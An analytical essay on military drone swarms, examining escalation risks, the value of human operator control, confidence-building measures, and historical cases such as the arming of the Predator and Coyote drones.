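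Single drones have already caused such disputes. Woodhams and Borrie describe an unarmed Indian drone that crossed the disputed border with China near Sikkim in December 2017. India said it had lost control of the aircraft because of a technical failure. China protested that India had "invaded Chinese airspace", but the two governments settled the matter through diplomats. In February 2018, Israel shot down an Iranian drone in its airspace and then bombed the Iranian forces in Syria that it believed had launched the drone. During those strikes, an apparently Syrian missile brought down an Israeli F-16. The responses differed largely because of how China already saw India and how Israel already saw Iran.

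A case in 2025 involved many more drones, though nothing suggests that they coordinated as a swarm. On the night of 9 September, Russian drones flew into Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told the Polish parliament the next day that there had been 19 intrusions over about seven hours, and that allied aircraft had shot down three or four drones. Many of the drones that crashed were Gerberas, a cheap model that Russia often uses as an unarmed decoy.

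Russia's defence ministry denied having planned to hit targets in Poland, and Belarus said that jamming had sent drones off course. Tusk insisted that the intrusion was not a mistake, while President Trump said that it could have been. The intent could not be determined from the wreckage, since a decoy sent to test Polish defences would look the same on the ground as one that had gone off course.

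Allied commanders and pilots dealt with the drones in the air, and elected governments decided what to do next. Poland requested consultations under Article 4 of NATO's treaty but did not invoke Article 5, the mutual defence clause. Two days later, NATO announced stronger air defences along its eastern border. Nobody had died, and the governments had time to talk before they acted. The case is good evidence for keeping people in charge of the response, but weaker evidence for having an operator on the attacking side, because drones of this kind usually follow a route programmed before launch.

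An operator could still make misreading less likely by keeping a swarm away from the border and calling it back when the other side reacts. An operator could also answer a warning. Woodhams and Borrie note that drones are less responsive than crewed aircraft to radio calls and signals from other pilots, which removes a common way of calming an encounter. The operator may have little time to act. If the drones are two kilometres from the border and fly towards it at 20 metres per second, the operator has 100 seconds to hear the warning, understand it and turn them round.

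Close control can also make an intrusion look worse. If the neighbour's leaders believe that a person directs every movement of the swarm, they will be more likely to think a border crossing was ordered. Woodhams and Borrie think that some states may send drones on provocative flights and then claim a malfunction. Such false claims would make real malfunctions harder to believe.

### Machines react faster than leaders can intervene

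*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes a crisis in which two states fear war and have deployed swarms close to each other. The software has to react to signs of an attack within a split second, by evading or counter-attacking before the enemy destroys the drones. One swarm's sensors mistake the glint of the sun for a rocket's flame, or a malfunction makes its drones move suddenly. The other swarm responds, and the two states are fighting before any leader hears about it.

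Altmann and Sauer support this scenario with examples from commerce. In April 2011, the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million because two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other. One program set its price just below the competitor's, and the other set its price about 27 per cent above. Each rule was reasonable on its own, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent in every round. At that rate, a book that started at $100 would have passed $23 million after 52 rounds.

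In the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs helped drive down American share prices within minutes, until automatic "circuit breakers" suspended trading. Scharre calls the military equivalent a "flash war". Altmann and Sauer add that a stock market has an authority that can pause trading for everyone, but there is no such authority above states.

The comparison is limited because a program can complete a sale almost instantly, while a drone flying at 20 metres per second needs more than eight minutes to cover ten kilometres. A flash war is therefore a danger mainly when the opposing swarms are already close together, or when one side responds with a faster weapon, such as a missile.

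Requiring an operator to approve every attack would slow the exchange down. If each side's software needs one second to respond to the other, there can be 300 responses in five minutes, compared with only ten if each has to wait 30 seconds for a person, and either side can break off after the first. But the slower side may lose its drones while it waits. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, who said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines, except for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber warfare. Work conceded that this might have to change if a competitor was more willing to delegate.

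Designers could make waiting less dangerous by letting the drones evade on their own but requiring a person's approval before they attack. If the threat was real, the side that waited would lose some drones, but a commander can accept losing cheap, uncrewed aircraft more easily than losing a warship full of sailors. A swarm could also have its own circuit breaker, such as a rule that it must stop firing after five shots until the operator renews its permission. The swarm could pause without a person's involvement, but someone would have to use the pause to find out what had happened.

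*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report from the research organisation RAND by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, drew on a *wargame*, an exercise in which people act out an imagined conflict, with AI and autonomous systems. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment. Wong and colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals of de-escalation. For example, a ship's crew may show restraint by stopping and turning the guns away, but software trained to recognise attacks may have no category for this.

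One exploratory game shows that speed can cause escalation among players who did not want it, but not how often this would happen in a real crisis. The finding about signals is more directly relevant to operators, because a person who understands that the other side is backing down can hold the swarm's fire if the swarm has not already responded.

Speed could also put pressure on national leaders. Michael Horowitz explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that a government may fear losing a conventional war so quickly that it has no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It may then authorize local commanders in advance to use those weapons, or plan to launch them on a warning alone. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that military AI can shorten the time for decisions even if no one builds it into nuclear forces,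 and that opaque recommendations from it can bias leaders towards acting.

Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt these dangers. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders dislike giving up control over whether a conflict escalates. If software detected missile launches sooner, leaders would have more time to think. Horowitz expects the risk to be greatest soon after armed forces adopt a system, when they trust it more than it deserves. After some failures they may trust it too little, and their expectations come to match its performance only with experience. The forecast is sensible, but Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability. If the forecast is right, human approval of a swarm's attacks matters most in its first years of service.

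### Fear of losing first encourages an early strike

Commanders who expect the enemy to destroy their weapons on the ground have a reason to use them first. Altmann and Sauer argue that swarms strengthen this incentive because the attacker risks no pilots, the drones can be cheap, and a swarm that arrives from many directions at once is hard to stop. Together these features favor whoever attacks first, though Altmann and Sauer do not consider any one of them decisive.

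The temptation to strike first grows as a first strike becomes more effective. Suppose a leader expects to lose 100 units of military strength if the enemy strikes first, 40 if the leader's own side strikes first, and nothing if there is no war. If the chance of an enemy attack is p, the expected loss from waiting is 100 × p, so striking first is the better choice only if p is above 40 per cent. Now suppose swarms make a first strike so effective that the side launching it loses only 10 units. The threshold drops to 10 per cent. The enemy's leaders make the same calculation, and each side's fear of being attacked gives the other more reason to fear an attack.

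Requiring a person to approve each attack does little to prevent a deliberate early strike, because the operators carry out the order once the leader has decided. Human review helps only indirectly, by catching false alarms that would make an enemy attack seem more likely than it is. It may even increase the danger, because a surprise attack becomes more attractive if one side knows that the other needs 30 seconds to approve a counter-attack. Dispersing the drones and keeping some out of the enemy's reach would do more to make waiting safe.

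The consequences would be worst between nuclear powers. Johnson argues in *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare* that swarms will combine greater range, accuracy, mass, coordination and speed, and may force nuclear-armed states to choose between using their weapons and losing them. Altmann and Sauer describe how this could happen. Small drones could attack missile launchers, command posts, antennas and sensors. Even if the attacker did not expect to disable a whole nuclear force this way, the possibility would make both sides more nervous.

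Horowitz is sceptical that such an attack could succeed. To destroy a country's mobile missile launchers, the attacker would have to track all of them at once, pass their positions to the weapons and hit them before they moved. A drone flying at 20 metres per second would take more than four hours to cover 300 kilometres, so an aircraft would have to carry the swarm much closer. Finding submarines is even harder, because small underwater vehicles have little power and communicate poorly.

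These are strong reasons to doubt that swarms will soon be able to disarm a nuclear power, but a state that fears such an attack may act on that fear even if the attack would have failed. In another article, *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Johnson expects AI's effect on stability to depend as much on what states believe it can do as on what it can actually do. Horowitz similarly concludes that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI.

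### Losing a machine can calm a crisis

Some of the best evidence on drones and escalation suggests that they can make a crisis less dangerous. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, and the United States said it had been over international waters. The shot was deliberate, since Iran's Revolutionary Guards publicly called it a warning, but President Trump suggested that someone on the Iranian side might have made a mistake.

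Trump called off planned air strikes on Iranian sites and wrote the next day that the expected 150 deaths would not have been proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead. "We had nobody in the drone," Trump said, adding that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The World (2022) also attributes the restraint to the aircraft being a drone.

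Lin-Greenberg gives two cases from 2015 that are easier to compare because they involved the same two states. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. However, a fighter jet also differs from a small drone in cost and military value.

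To separate these causes, Lin-Greenberg ran seven wargames with 28 people who had military experience. They worked in teams of three to five, each playing a group of American military planners. In the scenario, an invented country, Katunia, had used a missile to shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

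| | Teams that lost a drone (4) | Teams that lost a crew (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military recovery operation | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

The teams that had lost a drone proposed diplomatic protests, sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team agreed. On a team that had lost a crew, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." But even the teams that had lost a crew tried to limit the danger, for instance by attacking hangars in a way they hoped would cause few casualties.

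Seven teams is a very small sample, but all three that lost a crew recommended strikes and none of the other four did. If three teams would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost, the chance that they were exactly the three that lost a crew would be one in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited air strike. They preferred milder responses after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued.

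This is good evidence that the loss of a drone provokes American officers less than the loss of a crew. It doesn't show that human control is unnecessary, because a drone steered by a remote operator has nobody on board either, and its loss should provoke them just as little. The games also dealt with attacks on drones, not mistaken attacks by them. If a swarm kills soldiers by mistake, their government has lost people, and every team that had lost people in the games recommended strikes.

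In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make conflicts more frequent because they lower the risks of using force, but also make each one less likely to escalate. Another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames found that leaders who expect little retaliation may be readier to shoot down a rival's drones. Many small incidents could then create more danger than a few serious ones. For example, if each of ten drone incidents has a 2 per cent chance of leading to war, the combined risk is about 18 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single crewed incident that is five times as dangerous as each drone incident.

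The two sides may also judge the same flight differently. Woodhams and Borrie cite a study in which American military policymakers considered losing one of their own drones less serious than losing a crewed aircraft. It was much less clear that they would treat a foreign drone over American territory differently from a crewed intruder. A commander could therefore send a swarm because it seems less provocative and find that the neighbour sees no difference. Researchers remain divided on the overall effect. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, contrasts Lin-Greenberg's findings with a Center for Naval Analyses report that argued automated systems are likely to cause escalation but offered few real cases.

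Drones can also calm a crisis by gathering information. If surveillance shows that the other side's tanks are still in their depots, a state has less reason to fear an attack. Woodhams and Borrie object that this works only if the observed state can tell that the drones are just watching, which becomes harder as more states acquire armed drones.

### People escalate too

A person in charge may be angry, frightened or mistaken. Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines feel neither fear nor anger and have no instinct to protect themselves, so they can hold their fire longer. A soldier who sees a drone diving towards a trench will probably shoot, whereas armed forces can program a swarm not to respond until it has lost ten drones. This is a serious objection to the claim that human control always favours restraint, and it suggests that armed forces should build restraint into a swarm's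 rules as well as expecting it from an operator.

A rule is less useful in a situation that the people who wrote it did not foresee. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. It had shown only five missiles, and Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with so few. Altmann and Sauer list other false alarms of the period, including one that occurred after someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into a warning system. People had time to discover the errors because missiles and bombers took between ten minutes and several hours to arrive.

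Petrov used knowledge that the warning system lacked. A swarm operator might know that the two governments are negotiating, or that the other side is holding an exercise that week. But an operator who supervises a hundred drones through a single screen may have neither this knowledge nor the time to apply it. Someone has to pass the information from commanders and diplomats to the operator before the swarm meets the other side.

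Horowitz fears that a future Petrov may be less willing to doubt a more impressive machine. Samotin (2026) studied automation bias in a survey experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and calls the evidence on how armed forces use AI limited. Petrov's case shows that a person can stop a false alarm, but it is one success from a time when officers had less reason to trust computers.

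### An adversary cannot see who is in control

A swarm that asks an operator before every attack may look just like one that attacks by itself. Altmann and Sauer observe that the only difference may be a checkbox on a screen. No state would let a rival inspect its weapons' software, and engineers could alter the software within minutes of an inspection anyway. A government that keeps people in control therefore cannot easily prove it to its rivals.

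This makes human control less useful for reassuring an adversary, but no less useful for preventing accidents. If an operator stops a mistaken attack, there is no attack to retaliate against, whatever the adversary believes about the software. The problem is more serious when leaders fear a first strike, because they decide based on what they think the other side's weapons can do.

That fear may have less influence than the theory suggests. In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran crisis simulations as a randomised trial to explore players' uncertainty about how far a rival great power had adopted AI. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy. Players tended to combine diplomatic, economic and other means at every level. But the games concerned AI in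 general, and a government may worry more about a particular swarm near its border.

Altmann and Sauer suggest that a treaty could require each weapon to carry a "glass box" that records its sensor data and every exchange with its operators. If another state suspected an illegal attack, an international body could demand the encrypted records to check whether a person had approved it. The records would not stop a fast exchange between two swarms, but they could support a government's explanation if the crisis lasted for days. The government would have to hand them over quickly, however, and they might show that the operator had approved the mistaken attack.

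It is uncertain how much an explanation would help. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies of how people assign blame when humans and autonomous machines act together, though not in war. Participants blamed both machines and humans for breaking norms, and when they blamed one more, they blamed the other less. A government that attributes an attack to faulty software might therefore shift some blame away from the operator, but the victims would not necessarily consider the attack any less wrong.

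Research on autonomous weapons has mostly studied the public in the country that would use them. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans. The experiments varied the machine's autonomy and measured support for using force, trust in the system and blame for drone operators after a mistake that killed civilians. Those attitudes may influence whether a democracy buys and uses such weapons. But escalation depends on how the country that was hit responds, so a better test of whether human control prevents it would present that country's officials with the same hypothetical accident twice, once with a human operator to blame and once with an autonomous swarm.

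### Notification, hotlines and agreed conduct

*Confidence-building measures* are arrangements that help rivals avoid misunderstandings without requiring them to give up their weapons. One example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Another is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed to keep clear of each other's ships and not to simulate attacks on them.

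Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same model. It would give states a forum for sharing information about where they deploy military systems that use machine learning. Horowitz suggests building on the talks that the United States and China already hold about maritime incidents. Sixty countries have endorsed a 2023 political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. These steps help establish common principles, but neither specifies how close a swarm may fly to a foreign warship.

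Announcing drone patrols in advance would reduce the danger that other states misread them. If a state announced that forty unarmed drones would search a certain stretch of sea on Tuesday morning, its neighbours would be less alarmed when the drones appeared. A state planning an attack could make the same announcement, so observers would still have to check that the drones did what was announced. Armed forces that want to keep their patrols secret would also be reluctant to give notice.

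A hotline can help before drones arrive or after a first clash, but it cannot interrupt an exchange that lasts seconds. During the intrusion of September 2025, Belarus warned Poland that drones were heading its way, and Poland's top general later confirmed the warning. It came from an ally of Russia and required no treaty or new technology.

Agreed minimum distances would be more useful for swarms that might react to each other. If two swarms 12 kilometres apart fly straight at each other, each at 20 metres per second, they take five minutes to meet. In that time, an operator can notice the approach, call the other side and turn the drones away. Without such a buffer, an operator whose approval is required has only seconds to act.

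Altmann and Sauer considered a stricter agreement, under which the leading military powers would limit or rule out encounters between swarms and exclude nuclear weapons as targets. They thought it unlikely because the states would have to give up too much military capability, and preferred a treaty banning autonomous weapons altogether. Woodhams and Borrie suggested that states start more modestly, by discussing their rules of engagement for armed drones and making clear which actions they would consider unacceptable.

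Rules about distance are easier to verify than rules about autonomy, because radar can measure how far away a swarm is but not whether a person approves its attacks. Distance rules are more likely to hold in a crisis that neither side wants to become a war than in a war that has already begun. They also depend on control of the swarm, because a call to the other side's duty officer can turn back an approaching swarm only if that officer can quickly reach an operator with a working link to it.

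## The case that unarmed swarms could be armed later

A swarm that carries only cameras cannot shoot anyone by mistake, though it can still alarm a neighbour. Verbruggen wants its designers to plan for human control anyway, partly because "swarms could be armed at a later stage". Verbruggen also thinks research on unarmed swarms can help engineers build armed ones. Defence projects are hard to redirect once people have committed money, time and their reputations to them. Critical analysis therefore has to start early, because a project will probably go ahead unchanged if a problem with control comes up only at the end.

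Verbruggen writes only that unarmed swarms "could" be armed later, so a single example would confirm the claim. A designer should act on it only if the software that coordinates the drones would also work in an armed swarm, a weapon would be cheap to add, and armed forces would want to add one. Human control must also be harder to add later than to build in at the start, or designers could wait.

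### Three ways to arm a swarm

Suppose forty camera drones search a valley for vehicles. An armed force could attach small warheads to some of them, leave them unarmed and send the vehicles' positions to an artillery battery, or copy the coordination software onto a different drone that already carries a warhead. People call all three "arming" a swarm, but each involves very different work, and a different person can prevent a mistake in each case.

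| | What has to change | Who can still prevent a wrong strike |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon goes onto a node | The drone's structure, wiring and safety approval | The swarm's operator |
| The swarm finds targets for other weapons | A data link to a gunner or pilot | The gunner or pilot, who depends on the swarm's report |
| The software moves to an armed vehicle | The code, adapted to the new vehicle | The new vehicle's operator, for whom nobody designed the original controls |

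The quickest change is to use an unarmed swarm to find targets, because the drones don't need explosives. Verbruggen includes unarmed swarms because the information they gather can lead to deadly attacks. Israel reportedly used a swarm to locate targets in Gaza in 2021.

A commander can also mix armed and unarmed drones in one swarm. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, describes swarms in which light scouts fly ahead of armed drones, and notes that engineers had already shown on a small scale that new drones can join a swarm. Forty camera drones on a search could therefore become part of an armed swarm without anyone modifying them, if ten attack drones with compatible software joined them.

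### How the Predator got its missiles

The best-documented case of an unarmed drone being armed later is a single aircraft, the Predator. This slow American drone with a propeller at the back first flew in July 1994 and spent its early years filming the ground over Bosnia, Kosovo and Iraq. *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011) describes how the US Air Force armed it.

The Predator drone found targets for other aircraft before it carried weapons itself. During the Kosovo war of 1999, controllers could see a Serbian tank in the Predator's video but struggled to describe its position to the pilots who were supposed to bomb it. On 14 April, the Air Force gave engineers three weeks to add a laser designator, which marks a target with a beam that other aircraft can detect and guided bombs can follow. The engineers replaced the camera turret with one that the Navy was buying for its helicopters,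 and adapted the software. On 2 June, a Predator marked a building where a Serbian military vehicle had hidden, and a crewed A-10 dropped a 500-pound bomb on the building.

After the war, the Air Force removed the designators because they were not an official requirement. General John Jumper, who had suggested them, was furious when he found out after taking over Air Combat Command in early 2000. On 21 June, he told the Air Force's rapid acquisition office to plan for arming the Predator with the Hellfire, a 100-pound anti-tank missile designed for helicopters. The project received $3 million in July.

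The Predator's wings already had mounting points for loads of up to 100 pounds each, but engineers had to reinforce them with new ribs and brackets. The standard launcher released a missile only when its thrust reached 600 pounds, which might have torn off the wing, so the team had to lower that threshold to about 235 pounds. The team also had to connect the missile to the flight computer and to a new turret that combined cameras with a laser. The missile's software needed changes too, because helicopters fired it from below 2,000 feet and the Predator normally flew at about 15,000.

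Legal questions twice delayed work on arming the Predator. Engineers stopped for ten days while the Air Force sought approval from Congress for what counted as a new programme. A Pentagon committee then had to decide whether an armed Predator was a ground-launched cruise missile, which a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union prohibited. Until it decided, nobody could attach a missile to a complete aircraft, so the team removed the wings, propped them on sawhorses and ran wires from a test missile to the fuselage. By mid-October the team could only wait for approval, which came on 22 December.

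The team fired an unarmed Hellfire from a Predator in flight on 16 February 2001 and a live one on 21 February, eight months after Jumper's order. On 7 October, a crew in a parking lot at CIA headquarters fired a Hellfire from a Predator in combat for the first time, in Afghanistan.

Arming the Predator took eight months and $3 million, which is very little for a new kind of weapon, but it was an easy case. Its manufacturer had considered weapons from the start, which is partly why the wings had mounting points. It had also designed the aircraft around a pilot, so a crew was already steering the Predator and watching live video before it was armed. The same crew could look at a target, aim the laser and decide whether to fire. An operator who receives short reports from forty camera drones would still lack that live view after the drones were armed.

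### How the Coyote became an interceptor

The Coyote is a closer precedent because researchers did fly it in swarms. Parsch (2006), in *Raytheon Coyote*, traces the drone to a 2004 US Navy specification for a cheap, expendable aircraft that would extend the view of patrol planes. It is about 90 centimetres long, folds to fit in a tube and originally carried a video or infrared camera. It first flew in 2007, and from 2014 American weather scientists dropped Coyotes into hurricanes to collect data.

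In 2015 the Navy used the Coyote in a research programme called LOCUST, which launched drones from tubes in quick succession and had them share information. Raytheon, by then the manufacturer, added a warhead option. From about 2017, American forces developed the drone into a defence against other small drones. The Army's version needed a radio-frequency seeker to home in on its target, a fuze that detonates close to it, and a 1.8-kilogram warhead, nearly a third of the aircraft's 5.9 kilograms. According to Raytheon's *US Army deploys Howler counter-UAS capability into the battlefield* (2019), the company developed and fielded the whole system, including its radar, in 17 months. The Army declared it ready for use in 2019, some months before Verbruggen's paper appeared in December.

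An unarmed drone from swarm research had therefore already become a weapon. But LOCUST already had a military purpose when the Navy announced it, although the drones in its tests were unarmed. The Office of Naval Research's *LOCUST* (2015) described the programme as a way to "autonomously overwhelm an adversary", in attack or defence, with a person monitoring the drones and able to take over.

It is also unclear how much of the swarm research went into the weapon. Raytheon (2018) advertised that Coyotes could fly alone or "netted together in swarms", but an interceptor that a ground radar directs at one hostile drone does not need to coordinate with others. The precedent is good evidence that an armed force can put a warhead on a research drone, but much weaker evidence that LOCUST's software was carried over to the armed version. When the Army later wanted a better weapon, Raytheon built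 the Block 2, which Parsch considers effectively a missile. It has a jet engine, flies at 555 kilometres an hour instead of 130, and shares little with the original except its name and general shape.

### What a weapon costs in 2026

The Pentagon has since tried to make arming a small drone routine. Its Drone Dominance Program, a $1.1 billion effort to expand American drone production, opened a competition on 1 April 2026 for munitions that fit many different drones. The competition covered drones weighing 20 pounds or less, according to MeriTalk. *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones* (Terrill, 2026) reported in June that officials had reviewed 17 companies and announced five winners in May. Each won only $10,000, but drone makers in the programme now receive a list of the five as preferred suppliers.

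Some winners of a Pentagon prize for drone munitions describe arming a drone as almost trivial. Northrop Grumman says its munition requires "no redesigns". Bravo Ordnance, founded in 2025, built the first ten units of its munition 19 days after conceiving it. The company told the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems (*Five Companies Win the Pentagon’s Drone Munition Lethality Prize Challenge*) that it had fitted the munition to new drones with "little to zero physical modification". *Drone Dominance ‘R’ Us* (Barth, 2026) reports that Army engineers have a separate set of warheads that can go on almost any drone in use. The electronic device that arms these warheads can recognise which one is attached and adjust its settings.

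These people all have a product or project to promote, and the competition's rules give a more cautious account. The Drone Dominance Program wrote that the munition was still a "significant portion" of the total cost, and that every new pairing of drone and munition needed a separate integration and safety review. The government offered the winners this review for free, valuing it at about $500,000 per company. It expected the review to take about 45 days and did not promise approval.

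Whether a $500,000 review is expensive depends on how many drones a force buys. The programme wanted companies to be able to make about 60,000 munitions by August 2026. Spread over that many, the review costs about $8 per munition. For a swarm of 100 drones, it costs $5,000 per drone, more than any of the small drones or rovers in the OFFSET exercise at Fort Campbell cost. A force that skips the review can strap a hand grenade or the warhead of an anti-tank rocket to a drone, as soldiers in Ukraine have often done, but such improvised munitions frequently endanger their users or fail to explode.

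Fuzing and safety certification are real barriers for a laboratory or a small army but minor ones for a large buyer. Using the same munition on many drones lowers these barriers further, because the drones can share components and much of the safety evidence.

The rules also required every munition to show visibly whether it was armed, use a timer to stay safe near the launch site, arm by command, and have a way to end the mission or make the explosive harmless. An armed force that adds such a munition to a camera drone therefore also gets a basic means of stopping it. But the munition doesn't help an operator judge whether the drone has found a tank or a tractor.

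### What carries over from unarmed research

Much of a swarm's software is the same whether or not the drones are armed. In both cases, they have to divide a search area among themselves, avoid collisions and take over from drones that are lost. Kallenborn cites software designed to coordinate teams of drones that both gather intelligence and attack, and to choose their weapons and routes around air defences.

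Tests of an unarmed swarm carry over to an armed one less well than the code does. Two camera drones that photograph the same truck waste a few seconds, but if two attack drones dive at it, the swarm loses a drone for nothing. Each successful attack also leaves fewer drones to coordinate. Recognition errors matter even more. Suppose a surveillance swarm reports ten false vehicles for every real one. An analyst can discard the false reports, and the swarm may still be useful because it seldom misses anything. If an armed swarm used the same settings and attacked whatever it detected, ten of every eleven attacks would be wrong. Engineers who reuse the software therefore have to reconsider thresholds that worked well for surveillance.

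Armed forces do not always want to add weapons. In December 1971 the US Air Force fired a missile from a modified Firebee jet drone, but it never put the armed version into service. Air & Space's *Hellfire Meets Predator* adds that the Navy cancelled its DASH drone helicopter the same year, although the helicopter could carry torpedoes and nuclear depth bombs. Interest in drones faded as American involvement in Vietnam ended. In 1996, four years before Jumper's order, the Pentagon also opposed a proposal in Congress to test precision weapons with drones.

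Demand for armed drones is much stronger today. General Randy George, as chief of staff of the US Army, gave guidance that its drones should have lethal payloads, according to the U.S. Army's *Small drone live-fire sorties accelerate Army drone dominance*. A sensible designer would now expect proposals to arm a useful military drone, though they may not succeed.

### Why control is harder to add than a warhead

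The Air Force turned the Predator from a surveillance aircraft into a weapon in eight months, which seems at first to contradict Verbruggen's argument that defence projects are hard to redirect. But inertia did initially hinder arming, when the Air Force removed the laser designators because no document required them. The project changed direction when a senior general wanted it to and could find the money.

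This suggests a narrower version of Verbruggen's point. Defence projects change quickly when a powerful customer asks, but an engineer or outside reviewer who asks for better operator control late in a project usually lacks a powerful customer's support. The US Army, for example, came to rely on the Patriot system's automatic mode despite early warnings from its own researchers.

For a swarm built to send only positions, adding warheads with a standard mount also requires much less redesign than having an operator examine an image before every attack. To support that review, the drones may need better cameras and stronger links, and the display needs a place to show the image. These changes can shorten flight time or limit the size of the swarm.

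Some controls are easy to add later, though, such as the physical button engineers fitted to the US Navy's uncrewed boats after the towboat accident. Adding a time limit or a stop command to each drone may also require only modest changes. Verbruggen's argument for starting early is strongest for features that depend on the whole design, especially what the operator can see.

### Legal review of new weapons

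The law already requires an early check. States that have joined the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, would break international law. Verbruggen points out that the duty applies while they are still studying or developing it. Lawyers call this an Article 36 review, after the article of the protocol that requires it. (The disarmament organisation Article 36 has the same name.)

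A camera swarm can easily escape such a review because nobody has proposed a weapon. If the state waits until someone wants to add a warhead, the operator's display and the radio links will already exist. A swarm that finds targets for artillery may qualify as a means of warfare even without explosives, but a state that reviews only the artillery will miss it. If the software is later installed on an armed vehicle, reviewers may focus on the vehicle and give little scrutiny to code that has worked for years.

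Verbruggen also found that many states lack adequate procedures for these reviews. In joint development programmes, it was unclear whether each participating state carried out its own review. A partner that supplies only the coordination software might reasonably assume that the country adding the warhead will review the whole system, while that country assumes the software has already passed review.

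The Predator shows that a legal barrier capable of stopping a project can have little to do with human control. The project would have stopped if the Pentagon committee had decided that the aircraft was a cruise missile prohibited by treaty. The earlier delay was over the budget. Neither decision depended on how well the crew could identify a person on the ground. In early September 2001, officials still disagreed about whether the CIA could legally use the armed Predator. It was in combat within a month of the attacks of 11 September.

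A useful review would be repeated whenever the swarm's function changed, for instance when it began passing positions to a gunner, and would treat the operator's view of a target as part of the weapon. Such a review would slow the project down. It would be easier to enforce for a warhead, which somebody has to buy and attach, than for a data feed, which an officer can redirect in an afternoon.

### A claim that may cover too much

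Nearly any robotics research could help someone build an armed swarm. A method that stops drones colliding over a farm will also work over a battlefield. Kallenborn writes that engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed some of the first drone swarms, and that a 2013 survey found 13 places testing swarm technology, most of them run by universities. If the possibility of later arming made a project weapons research, all of these projects would count, and so would much of computer science.

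This is a strong objection to using the claim as a general test, but it matters less when reviewers assess a specific project. A collision-avoidance method is several steps from an attack, while a swarm that recognises and follows people, uses military radios and can carry another two kilograms is much closer. Reviewers could ask what an armed force would still have to build, and concentrate on projects that lack only a munition or a data link.

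Others may object that the claim is out of date, because armed forces no longer need to wait for unarmed research. In 2020, Kallenborn wrote that most swarms were designed as sensor platforms, but the Golden Horde programme was already working on weapons that coordinate with one another. The swarm test in Florida in January 2026 used live explosives. Verbruggen had expected operational military swarms to be decades away.

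Buyers increasingly order the drone and its weapon together. Companies in the Drone Dominance Program's second competition, held in August 2026, had to deliver 120 attack drones with 20 lethal munitions ready for explosives, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners, according to Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026). Attack drones in such numbers give swarm developers many armed vehicles to run their software on, though the drones do not necessarily form swarms.

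For military programmes, the claim that unarmed swarms could be armed later now mostly describes what has already happened. Designers of an armed swarm have reason to take control seriously without any argument about the future. The claim still applies to software, because code from an unarmed project can be reused in an armed drone even if nobody fits a warhead to the project's own drones.

### Civil and border-security research

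The claim that unarmed swarms could be armed later matters most for projects that are not intended to produce weapons. ROBORDER, a project under the European Union's civil research programme Horizon 2020, aimed to develop a swarm of different uncrewed vehicles to watch borders and detect crime and threatening situations. Verbruggen reports that a leaked internal ethics review dismissed the risk that the technology would spread, but did not discuss how EU member states might use it. Rules that exclude lethal autonomous weapons from EU defence funding do not settle how member states might use the technology either.

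A more immediate concern in such a project than arming the drones is probably that armed guards could act on the swarm's reports. If a border swarm mistakenly reported a family crossing at night as a threat, guards could respond with violence even though the drones were unarmed. Researchers can reduce this danger by showing how uncertain an identification is, recording what the swarm reported, and agreeing with the border agency on who may receive the data and for what purpose.

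Planning for weapons makes sense when it takes little work. Suppose a stop command that every drone obeys takes one week to build at the start and ten weeks to add later. If the only reason to build it were that someone might arm the swarm, building it early would save time on average whenever the chance of arming was above 10 per cent. But a border swarm needs the command anyway, because it may drift towards an airport or across the frontier. By contrast, a full display for judging and approving strikes would take months, serve no purpose in the civil project, and bring the swarm closer to being a weapon.

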